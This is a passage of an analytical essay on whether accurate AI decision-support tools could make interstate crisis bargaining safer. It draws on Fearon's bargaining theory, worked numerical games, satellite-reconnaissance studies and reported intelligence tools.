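# Could AI decision-support systems improve crisis bargaining when models are accurate and leaders understand their limits?

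## Crisis bargaining, AI decision support and the two conditions

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states, through offers, threats and military moves, in which either side may go to war. The dispute may be over territory, an ally or a weapons programme. Much of the modern theory starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Wars keep happening even though both sides know beforehand that they will lose lives and money by fighting. They could avoid those losses by agreeing at the start to whatever settlement the war would end in.

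States may fight because their leaders are irrational, or because leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon did not deny either explanation, but he asked whether two states could still fight if their leaders were rational and took those losses into account. This narrower question helps separate the wars that better information might prevent from those it could not.

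### The range of settlements both sides prefer to war

Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and the war costs each side 10. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. B prefers peace if it keeps more than 30, which means that A takes less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs, so some range exists whenever war is costly. In Fearon's notation, the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B, where *c*A and *c*B are the two sides' costs of war.

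Those costs depend on more than casualties and money, because Fearon measures them against what each side stands to gain. A state that cares intensely about the prize therefore has a low *c* even if it expects heavy losses. This means that *c* partly reflects resolve, the cost a state will bear rather than give way. If B comes to care more about the prize and its *c* falls from 10 to 5, the most that A can take without a war falls from 70 to 65. This can happen without any change in B's army, and A may have no way of seeing it.

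The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that leaders do not enjoy gambling with the fate of their states, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon allows that indivisible prizes could explain some wars, since two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but he finds this less convincing than his other two explanations. States can usually add side-payments or link one issue to another, and where they cannot, he suspects that domestic politics is the real obstacle.

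### Why states miss it

Fearon's first main explanation is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose A still puts its own chance of winning at 0.6, but B has a weapon that A has never seen and puts its own chance at 0.7. A now holds out for 50 and B for 60, and no division of 100 satisfies both. Private information alone is not a full explanation, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know. But each also wants a good deal. A state that would settle for 30 has reason to insist that it needs 45, and its rival, knowing this, discounts such claims. A state may also hide its strength, since revealing a plan of attack can spoil the plan. Acts that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops, are more believable than words, but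 they can bring war closer.

Fearon finds both kinds of concealment in the historical record. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change minds in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew what a decade of military reform had achieved. It could not usefully share this knowledge, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

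In the second main explanation, the commitment problem, a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. This may happen even when the two sides have no secrets and understand each other perfectly. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. A large advantage in striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and only 0.45 if B did. A now needs at least 65 to be content to wait, while B will wait only if A takes no more than 55, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and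 make other problems harder to solve. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state fights now because a rising rival cannot commit to restraint later.

### What AI decision support does

An AI decision-support system is software that gives people forecasts, assessments or options and leaves the decision to them. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), which introduces a collection of articles on AI and the decision to fight, describes two ways AI could enter that decision. One is automated self-defence, where a machine's response to a cyberattack, for example, could itself start a war. The other is decision support, where people still make the final decision.

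They also separate tools used in the war room from those used on the battlefield, which are the subject of much of the public argument about military AI. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a study group's white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes Israel's Lavender and Gospel as data-processing systems for high-precision targeting. Targeting tools help armed forces find and select things to strike in a war that has already begun. The tools that matter for crisis bargaining help leaders assess what a rival government wants, what it would fight for and what it is likely to do next. Both kinds can leave the final decision to a person, so human control doesn't distinguish them.

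Much of this work is intelligence fusion, which means combining scattered material into something a person can read. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Frank Bajak, Associated Press, 2024) described a CIA tool named Osiris that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using. It writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers follow-up questions. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also described planned AI "coworkers" that would help draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's standards. A president who never uses such a tool could still read conclusions that were first drafted by AI.

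Other systems forecast attacks. According to Bajak, Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. Its system draws on more than 5,000 streams of open data, including news and satellite images. An earlier tool, Raven Sentry, warned US forces of attacks in Afghanistan. The Decoder reported that by October 2020 it was about 70 per cent accurate, similar to human analysts, but much faster.

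A third use is to simulate the rival. CIA analysts have long compiled profiles of foreign leaders to predict their behaviour, and the agency has built a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers. *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, reports that the agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply his staff deployed the chatbot, but gives no figure for how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would.

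People can use a simulation of this kind to explore possibilities or to predict events, and the two uses require different standards of proof. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, models political leaders from psychologists' ratings of them. In *ARENA* (2026), its researchers ran 16 scenarios of a ceasefire breaking down in Ukraine, ten times each, with seven simulated leaders. HCSS says ARENA is "not a forecasting tool" and offers the results as hypotheses for discussion. By contrast, the company Anadyr Horizon uses its North Star software to simulate world leaders and forecast conflicts, according to NDTV. Its founder hopes the predictions will help diplomats and politicians negotiate better.

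Finally, some software lists and compares options. Thunderforge, a US military project, combines large language models with simulations and war games played by software agents to help planners weigh possible courses of action. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit described it as offering both planning and decision support (release quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense One (2025) reported that US Indo-Pacific Command was preparing in spring 2025 to bring it into a large exercise.

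Most of these tools serve analysts and planners rather than the people who decide on war. Erskine and Miller think AI already contributes to such decisions indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis, and they expect it to play a more direct role soon. There is little public information about how well the tools perform, and much of it is what officials and vendors have chosen to disclose.

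### The two conditions

The claim is that AI advice could make crisis bargaining safer if the models are accurate and leaders understand the models' limits. Both conditions are easy to meet when defined loosely, so they need precise definitions.

Accuracy means how often a model is right about the quantity the decision depends on. In crisis bargaining, that is the rival's resolve, its costs of war and its likely response to a particular offer or threat. In the example above, A needs to know that B will fight if A takes more than 70. A model's good record on some other quantity is weak evidence that it can predict this. Raven Sentry's 70 per cent figure was for insurgent attacks, which are frequent enough for analysts to check the predictions. The Rhombus forecast was more relevant, but a high probability of invasion does not show which concession, if any, would have prevented it. A bargainer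 needs conditional predictions, such as what B would do if A asked for 60 or for 68. A can make only one of those demands at a given moment and will never observe the response to the other, so the model's accuracy would be hard to measure even with patient testing.

The accuracy A needs depends on how much it plans to demand. If A asks for 55, it can misjudge B's limit by a wide margin and still have peace, but if it asks for 69, a small error leads to war.

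Accuracy cannot mean certainty either. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed decision-support systems for military commanders and concluded that nobody can fully eliminate uncertainty about what the enemy will do. It also warned that data about war are scarce and that deception can skew them. A workable standard is that the model should be right about the rival's resolve, costs and responses more often than the advice leaders would otherwise have. Any probabilities it gives should also be calibrated. If it gives an 80 per cent chance that a rival will back down in many cases, the rival should back down in about four-fifths of them.

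The second condition, understanding, concerns both what leaders know and how they act. A leader must first know how often the model is wrong on the relevant kind of question. The Rhombus forecast shows how easily this information is left out. Bajak reported one striking success but not how many invasions the system had predicted that never happened, and without that count nobody can tell how much weight its 80 per cent figure deserved. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Bajak that generative AI was best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", which is a sensible attitude but doesn't give a leader the error rate either.

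The leader must also know the conditions in which the model was tested and what it cannot observe. CSET notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and a grave crisis may well be such a setting. *AI and expertise*, an article in a CIA journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as a delegation of leaders' senses, because a policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. A model cannot do so either, unless a human source or an intercepted message has put those deliberations into its data. In 1904, as Fearon notes, most European observers shared Russia's low opinion of the Japanese army, so a model that had only published opinion to learn from would probably have repeated the mistake with great confidence.

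Such knowledge matters only if it changes what the leader does. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool as much as its record on that kind of question warrants. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than that, and algorithm aversion is rejecting output that is more reliable than the alternative. The analysts who worked with Raven Sentry seem to have come close to calibrated trust. The Decoder reported that they did not treat its warnings as infallible and used them to decide where to point spy satellites and other classified systems. But they knew its error rate and could check its warnings, while a leader trying to judge a rival's resolve may be able to do neither. Fluent prose also makes calibration harder. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article from a CIA journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that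 analysts may give them too much weight.

There are three views on the claim. The first is that accurate advice about a rival's strength and resolve would make settlements easier to reach, because it would correct misjudgements that keep leaders from seeing which settlements both sides would prefer to war. The second is that accuracy would leave the main causes of war in place, because rivals would still have reasons to bluff and conceal information, and forecasts cannot make promises binding. The third is that AI advice distorts its recipients' judgement even when it is accurate, so better models would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

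## The view that accurate advice makes settlements easier to reach

On this view, accurate advice would make crises safer even if leaders became no more peaceful or generous. A government that wants as much as it can get without a war still has good reason to learn how much its rival would concede before fighting.

None of the writers who make this case wants a machine to make the final decision, but they disagree about what the advice should contain, especially whether it should include predictions.

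### What leaders could learn

A government can often see that its rival has moved troops, but it has to guess whether the rival is preparing to attack or is afraid of being attacked. A threat that could deter an aggressor would make a frightened government more frightened. International relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think AI could help leaders tell these situations apart. *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a Scimex press release on their paper, summarises their argument that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help decipher a rival's multiple motives. Khrushchev, for example, might have sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 to protect the island from invasion, to offset American superiority in long-range weapons or to gain leverage over Berlin. Each motive would have called for a different offer from Washington.

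Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, expects AI to make nuclear crises more dangerous, but he fairly describes the more hopeful view. On his reading, Holmes and Wheeler think that detached analysis could help leaders take the other side's perspective and find more room for restraint. Because they accept that a machine cannot feel fear or trust, they want it to complement human judgement. Software without emotions can still misclassify a frightened government as aggressive, so this argument also depends on accurate models.

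Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, wants the US military to use AI to estimate how an adversary would respond to each course of action. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which first ran in RealClearDefense, he describes a model that would combine profiles of individual Chinese leaders with China's assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side believes it has at stake. He rules out giving a computer authority over nuclear use.

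Peters illustrates the output with a conventional American strike that destroys a naval base on Hainan island during a war with China. His imaginary model estimates a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on US bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that China does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam, and a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

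This is close to what a bargainer needs, because the forecast depends on what one's own side does. But the two nuclear responses have a combined probability of 12 per cent, and a commander can judge that risk only by comparing it with the forecasts for a smaller strike and for no strike. Peters concludes that if AI models can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them, but he offers no evidence that they can. He also writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the conflicts in a King's College London study. King's College London gives that figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and reports that actual use was less common.

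In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the real value of AI lies in "mapping pathways", or tracing the many routes by which a crisis could escalate, settle or end, and that prediction is the wrong standard. He gives a language model a collection of military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint at each decision. He then runs the same scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions. His scenarios include a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035 that also involves Russia.

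Keay's case rests on how little experience anyone has of nuclear crises. Theorists have had to rely on a few historical episodes, abstract models and small numbers of wargames. He thinks the worst strategic disasters come from overconfidence in simple ideas of how a war will go. A leader who expects a short confrontation might change course if the software showed the many ways it could become a long one. The software might also find a settlement that none of the leader's advisers had proposed.

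A map of this kind could be useful even without the likelihood of each route, but a leader choosing between a large demand and a small one needs at least a rough idea of the odds, which the map alone doesn't provide. If a simulated crisis ends in stalemate in 300 of 500 runs, a busy reader will probably infer a 60 per cent chance of stalemate, although the count describes how the model behaved under the conditions the researcher chose. Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people supported one of his main results, about when nuclear use becomes plausible, but he had also given the model lessons from wargames, so the exercises and the model may not be independent sources of evidence.

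Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that AI could also give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile launch by detecting it sooner. With less pressure, leaders could think more slowly and would be more likely to spot a false alarm. The software would only need to detect a physical event quickly and reliably, which is much easier than judging a rival's resolve.

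### How better advice could prevent a war

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how advice about a rival's resolve could work. None of these writers has proposed this game.

A and B again dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 10, so war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A. This time A does not know B's cost of war. If B is tough, its cost is 5, so war is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35 to B and it will let A take up to 65. If B is soft, its cost is 30, so war is worth 10 to B and it will let A take up to 90. A believes B is tough with probability 0.4. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

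Only two demands make sense for A, 65 and 90. Both types accept 65, but only the soft type accepts 90. A demand between the two carries the same risk of war as 90 and gains A less if accepted, while a demand below 65 gains A less than 65 without reducing the risk. Demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average, which is more than the certain 65. A therefore demands 90, and war follows 40 per cent of the time.

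A understands the risk of demanding 90 and takes it because the expected payoff is higher. If *q* is the probability that B is tough, the demand is worth 90 − 40*q* on average, which is more than 65 whenever *q* is below 0.625. A will settle for less only if new information raises its estimate of *q* above 0.625.

Now A has a tool that correctly identifies B's type 80 per cent of the time, whichever type B is. A's leader knows this figure, and B does not try to fool the tool. The average results over 100 such crises would be as follows.

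| | Tool's result: tough | Tool's result: soft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is tough | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| B is soft | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Bayes' rule gives the leader's new belief after each result. When the result is "tough", the probability that B really is tough is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

This is above 0.625, so A asks for 65 and both types accept. When the result is "soft", the probability that B is tough is

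(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14.

A then asks for 90. War breaks out only in the 8 crises where the tool misclassifies a tough B as soft, so the risk of war falls from 40 per cent to 8 per cent.

The tool makes 20 mistakes in 100 crises. In 12 of them, A takes a soft B for a tough one and settles for 65 when B would have let it take 90. These 12 mistakes reduce A's share of the prize but do not start a war, and they account for the entire rise in B's average result, from 20 to 23. A's own average rises only from 74 to 75.8, so a government that cared only about its share of the prize and its own losses from war would have a fairly weak reason to buy the tool, even though it prevents four-fifths of the wars.

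A less accurate tool may have no effect. If its accuracy is *a*, the probability that B is tough after a "tough" result is 0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*)), which reaches 0.625 when *a* is about 0.71. Below that accuracy, A is still willing to gamble after a "tough" result, so a rational leader demands 90 whatever the tool shows and the risk of war stays at 40 per cent. Just above it, the risk drops to about 11 per cent, then falls steadily to zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes from crossing this threshold, and models might improve for a long time before they make any difference to crises.

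The leader's understanding matters as much as the model's accuracy. Suppose the tool is right 80 per cent of the time but the leader believes the figure is 70. The leader ignores it, and the risk of war is still 40 per cent. Horowitz uses the term "trust gap" for cases where a technology works better than its users believe. He thinks people often trust a new technology too much at first and then too little, and that experience eventually brings trust into line with performance. Too much trust does less harm in this game. A leader who followed a tool that was right only 65 per cent of the time would get a slightly worse bargain, but the risk of war would still fall to 14 per cent. That result depends on A starting out ready to gamble. If B were probably tough, A would begin by asking for 65, and a mistaken "soft" result could cause a war that would not otherwise have happened.

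### Evidence from reconnaissance satellites

Horowitz notes that there isn't yet enough evidence to say how AI affects stability between nuclear powers. Reconnaissance satellites, an older technology, provide the nearest real test of the general idea. According to Muszyński-Sulima's *Cold War in Space* (2023), they gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War.

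*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined whether reconnaissance satellites made serious conflict less likely, using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. It measured serious conflict by high-casualty militarised disputes, which are clashes between states in which many people die. A pair was significantly less likely to become involved in such a dispute when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke add that the finding held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

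"Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is large. Neither the abstract nor the authors' summary for general readers gives the size of the effect. States also did not acquire satellites at random, a problem for the comparison that statistical controls can reduce but not remove. The first two owners were the superpowers, whose nuclear arsenals gave them another strong reason to avoid a serious clash.

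Even if satellites did prevent wars, AI advice might not do the same. Early and Gartzke think satellites work mainly by making surprise attacks harder. An attacker that knows it is being watched expects to lose the advantage of surprise, and a defender that can see no attack coming has less reason to strike first. In Fearon's terms, this eases a commitment problem, because each side gains less by breaking the peace suddenly. The tool in the game above instead shows A how much B is willing to concede, which satellites cannot observe.

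Early and Gartzke acknowledged this gap in an article for Good Authority, a political science site, during Russia's build-up around Ukraine. They argued that Russia could no longer launch a surprise invasion because of satellites, and that the size of the force it would now need might make Putin hesitate. But they also wrote that satellites help with the "what" of international affairs and are not an effective way to answer the "why". Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. One war does not overturn a sixty-year pattern, but in this case governments could see the troops and still had to guess what Putin would do with them. An AI adviser would have to be accurate about a leader's intentions.

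Another important difference is whether the enemy knows about the source of information. A spy who finds a hole in the enemy's defences has to keep it secret, or the enemy will repair it. Early and Gartzke think this tempts a state to use the secret in an attack rather than as leverage in a negotiation. Satellites create less of this temptation because everyone knows about them and they are hard to block, so both sides can take what they reveal into account in bargaining. An AI assessment of a rival would normally be secret. If it showed that B would accept a hard bargain, A could use it to get a better settlement, as in the game. But if it revealed a hidden weakness in B's air defences, A might do better by attacking before B found out.

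### A wargame about the rival's AI

Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias apply the same reasoning to AI in *Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that restraint becomes harder to encourage when each side knows less about the other's capabilities and resolve, so algorithms that reduce this uncertainty are likely to support deterrence. They compare the result to a weather forecast, which can describe what is known and what is not but cannot lift the fog of war. They also complain that many warnings about AI and escalation had never been tested.

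Their own test was a pair of tabletop exercises in 2023 with 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented a fictional nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same information about the crisis and the military balance. They also told one group how far the rival had adopted AI, and told the other that this was unknown. The rival's moves followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a standoff to limited strikes and then widespread conventional attacks.

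The two groups did not differ statistically significantly in the mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools they chose at the start, how forceful those choices were, which parts of the rival's military network they wanted to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, players who knew about the rival's AI preferred limited strikes that left a way out, while those who did not know chose a more aggressive conventional response, which they described as escalating to de-escalate.

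This fits the idea that ignorance about a rival makes a crisis more dangerous, but the support is weak. Only one of the six reported comparisons was statistically significant. If the comparisons were independent and the authors used the usual 5 per cent threshold, at least one would be significant by chance about a quarter of the time. With only 29 players, the five null results could also conceal real differences, and the authors call for more observations and a wider range of participants. The larger problem is that the experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not whether they had an AI adviser themselves, so it cannot show whether such advice improves decisions.

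### The India–Pakistan report

In one reported case, software may have helped during a real crisis between nuclear powers. Johnson writes that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent India–Pakistan crisis, making it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for preparations for nuclear escalation. If so, this is the kind of benefit the optimists predict.

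Johnson makes the claim in one sentence of a long article and credits it to "recent reports", with a footnote. In that sentence he doesn't date the crisis, name the tools or say which government's analysts used them. The "analytic tools" may not be AI in the modern sense. The article went through peer review, but reviewers of a theoretical argument would not normally investigate a passing example. However, the claim counts against Johnson's thesis, so he had little reason to exaggerate it.

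He probably means the crisis of May 2025, when India fired missiles into Pakistan and Pakistan retaliated. The danger he describes was real then. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026), any Pakistani missile launch carried the risk that India would mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Near the end of the fighting, there were also reports that Pakistan had convened, or was about to convene, its National Command Authority, which oversees its nuclear weapons. An analyst who could show that a particular base was quiet would have had valuable information for a worried government.

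But there are other reasons why neither side misread the other in this way. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* found that both governments tried to calibrate their escalation and that there was less open nuclear signalling than in many of their earlier crises. It also found that each side's actions sometimes surprised the other. Even if the tools clarified what was happening at the bases, they evidently did not make the two governments predictable to each other.

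The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, found that AI-enabled disinformation had distorted perceptions of the battlefield in the same crisis and could have prolonged the conflict. AI has also reportedly misled analysts themselves. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* (2026) described a US military analyst's AI-generated intelligence report about a Chinese ship, which contained false information. Neither the analyst's command nor the Pentagon had commented officially. That unconfirmed story and Johnson's single sentence about India and Pakistan support opposite conclusions, and both are weak evidence.

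## The view that accuracy leaves the main causes of war in place

Critics of the hopeful view can accept that AI models may become very accurate. They object that states fight for reasons that better forecasts do not remove and may even strengthen. The theory behind this objection concerns information of any kind, and much of it predates current AI, so applying it to AI advice is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the theory's results depend on what a government knows, not how it learned it.

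### How better information can start a war

In the earlier game, A thought B was probably soft, so A was willing to risk war until the tool made it more careful. The same tool can have the opposite effect on a government that starts out careful. Suppose A instead believes B is tough with probability 0.7, and nothing else changes. A tough B will still let A take up to 65, and a soft B up to 90. Demanding 90 gives A an average of 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62, which is less than the 65 it can get for certain. So A demands 65, both types accept, and there is no war.

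Now A gets the tool that identifies B's type correctly 80 per cent of the time. In 100 such crises, it gives a "soft" result 38 times, and B is soft in 24 of these and tough in 14. After a "soft" result, the probability that B is tough is 14/38, or about 0.37. A gambles whenever this probability is below 0.625, so A demands 90 and the 14 tough Bs fight, which raises the risk of war from zero to 14 per cent.

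The crisis has become more dangerous even though the tool is accurate and A's leader understands its limits. The leader knows the tool's error rate and applies it correctly, which raises A's average result from 65 to 68.9. B's average result falls from 35 to 29. B loses more than A gains, and the difference is the value lost in the wars. The tool is also more accurate than A's best guess without it, which was that B is tough and would have been right 70 per cent of the time.

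The effect of a tool therefore depends on what A believed beforehand.

| Tool's accuracy | Risk of war if B is tough 40% of the time | Risk of war if B is tough 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 40% | 28% |
| 70% | 40% | 21% |
| 80% | 8% | 14% |
| 90% | 4% | 7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

When B is probably tough, A rightly ignores any tool that is less than about 58 per cent accurate. The risk of war peaks at 29 per cent just above that point, because the tool is barely good enough to act on. The risk falls as the tool improves and returns to zero when the tool is perfectly accurate.

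*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) reaches a related result with a more general model. One state does not know its chance of winning a war and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. It receives one piece of good or bad news, perhaps from spies, before making a single demand. Either kind of news reduces its uncertainty but also changes how much it thinks it can get. If the two sides' costs of war add up to a fifth of the prize, Fey's formulas give an 80 per cent risk of war without any news, 84 per cent after bad news and 67 per cent after good news. After bad news the state lowers its demand, but not by enough to offset the greater strength it now expects its rival to have.

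Good and bad news are equally likely in this model, so the average risk in that example falls to about 76 per cent. The average risk also falls whenever the two sides' costs add up to less than half the prize. Fey's result is mostly a warning that particular pieces of news can raise the risk. In the tough-or-soft game, the average risk rises too, because A's initial demand carries no risk and any information that changes that demand can only add risk.

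Fey and Ramsay show that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about their chances, so a tool that corrected excessive optimism would not prevent every war. A confident forecast could also remove a reason for restraint, because uncertainty can make governments cautious. *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who found that states stay out of wars they might otherwise join when the outcome is uncertain.

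Supporters of AI advice can answer that the danger comes from tools that are good but not good enough, and that A gambles only because war would cost it so little. If war cost A more than about 38, instead of 10, A would keep asking for 65 even after a "soft" result. A nuclear war would cost far more than that, so a government facing a nuclear rival would have good reason not to act on such a result. However, a more accurate tool would make A willing to gamble even when war would cost it more. At 95 per cent accuracy, A would gamble unless war cost it almost 200, twice the value of the prize, and the gamble would carry a 3.5 per cent risk of war.

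*A Spy in the Fold*, a University of Virginia dissertation, analysed the text of the US president's daily intelligence briefings from 1961 to 1973 and found that high-grade intelligence lowered the likelihood of crisis events by 7.5 to 14 percentage points. The study covers one country in one period, and it measures how often crises arose, whereas the game starts with a crisis already under way. Good intelligence might prevent many crises and still encourage harder demands in the ones that remain.

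### Rivals that hide, bluff and arm

So far B has not responded to the tool. Real governments know that others are watching them, and they have reasons to be hard to read.

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) studied a large class of models in which two states begin with no secrets from each other. Each state invests in its armed forces, and then the two bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight, and the result depends on what each has built. Meirowitz and Sartori found that states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

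A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Before the crisis, B can secretly spend 5 on shelters and air defences that cut its cost of war from 30 to 5, which turns a soft B into a tough one. A cannot stay sure whether B has spent the money, because either belief would give B a reason to do the opposite. If A were sure that B had spent it, A would demand 65 and leave B with 35, so B would do better to save the 5 and still get 35. If A were sure that B had not spent it, A would demand 90 and leave B with 10, so B would do better to spend the 5 and fight for 35.

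The outcome is stable only if both sides are unpredictable. B arms with probability 0.625, and A demands 65 in 80 per cent of crises and 90 in the rest. War breaks out when A demands 90 and B has armed, which happens in 12.5 per cent of crises. Neither side had private information at the start, but B created some because it would have done worse by being predictable.

States can also create private information by studying themselves. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests, before its rival makes an offer. The rival cannot see whether it has done so. If learning is very expensive, the state never does it and there is peace. If learning is cheap, the state always does it and the rival plans its offer accordingly. The risk of war is highest in between, partly because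 the rival may make an offer suited to an informed state, which a state that is still uninformed will refuse. Software that simulates a country's own forces would make this kind of learning cheaper. In this model, war becomes more likely as the cost falls from prohibitive to moderate, and the risk declines again only if the cost falls further.

A rival may also try to deceive the tool. If B learns that A's software relies on troop movements and official speeches, a soft B can move troops and give speeches as a tough B would, so the tool rates both types as tough. An 80 per cent success rate measured on rivals who weren't trying to deceive the tool would no longer apply, and once A realised this, it would be as uncertain about B as it was without the tool. Tough states may have reason to look soft, since a rival that underestimates them may be easier to surprise. Fearon lists China's entry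 into the Korean War in 1950 among the cases where one side misjudged another's willingness to fight. American leaders had seen few of the preparations they expected before a Chinese attack.

Suppose a tough B has its own model, which correctly predicts that B would fight if A demanded more than 65. B would like A to know this, but sending A the output would achieve little, because a soft B could easily produce a report with 65 in it too. Fearon proves that when making an announcement does not itself affect B's payoff, and A does not choose its demand at random, A will demand the same amount whatever B announces.

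To make the report convincing, B would have to hand over the model and its data, including where its forces are and where they are weak. Like Japan in 1904, B would weaken itself by explaining its strength. A speaker on *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a podcast from the journal International Security, described the same problem with secret capabilities in general.

*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey, 2015) gives historical examples of soldiers and leaders who credibly revealed their capabilities without giving up much. Lindsey argues that states often conceal their capabilities, even when the other side would believe a disclosure, because secrecy gives them an advantage in battle. AI would not remove that motive. In a later dissertation, Lindsey (2016) argued that states often fail both to disclose information about themselves and to gather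 it about their opponents. He concluded that uncertainty can still lead to war even when states are able to gather information.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) is more optimistic about communication, arguing that even private threats can carry information. Making a threat can be dangerous because it changes how other states see the country that makes it, so a country that threatens anyway is probably more resolved than one that stays silent. But Trager also finds that resolved states sometimes choose not to reveal their resolve, and that war can follow. A model trained on diplomatic messages could learn something from threats but would still miss the resolved states that stayed silent.

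A good tool can still help when the rival adapts to it. If A could detect with 80 per cent accuracy whether B had armed, the risk of war in the arming game would fall from 12.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. B would arm more often, in 87 per cent of cases, because A would be more likely to notice if it had not. A would expect this and gamble less. This is an important point in favour of AI advice, but it assumes that B cannot get better at hiding its decision or make the tool less accurate.

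### Promises that a forecast cannot make binding

Commitment problems would remain even if both sides had perfect information. Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize each year, worth 100 this year and 300 in total over all later years. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, and from next year A's chance of winning will be only 0.2. The winner of a war takes every prize from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. Both sides know all of this.

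War now is worth 0.6 × 400 − 10 = 230 to A. B can concede at most all of this year's prize, 100. From next year, war would be worth 0.8 × 300 − 10 = 230 to B, so B will never let A have more than 70 of the remaining 300. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 70 = 170 to A, which is less than 230, so A attacks.

B would willingly make concessions to prevent this, because war now is worth only 0.4 × 400 − 10 = 150 to it. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 240 in total and B 160 to war. But B would have to give A 140 in later years, when it could limit A to 70, and A knows that B would then have no reason to keep its word.

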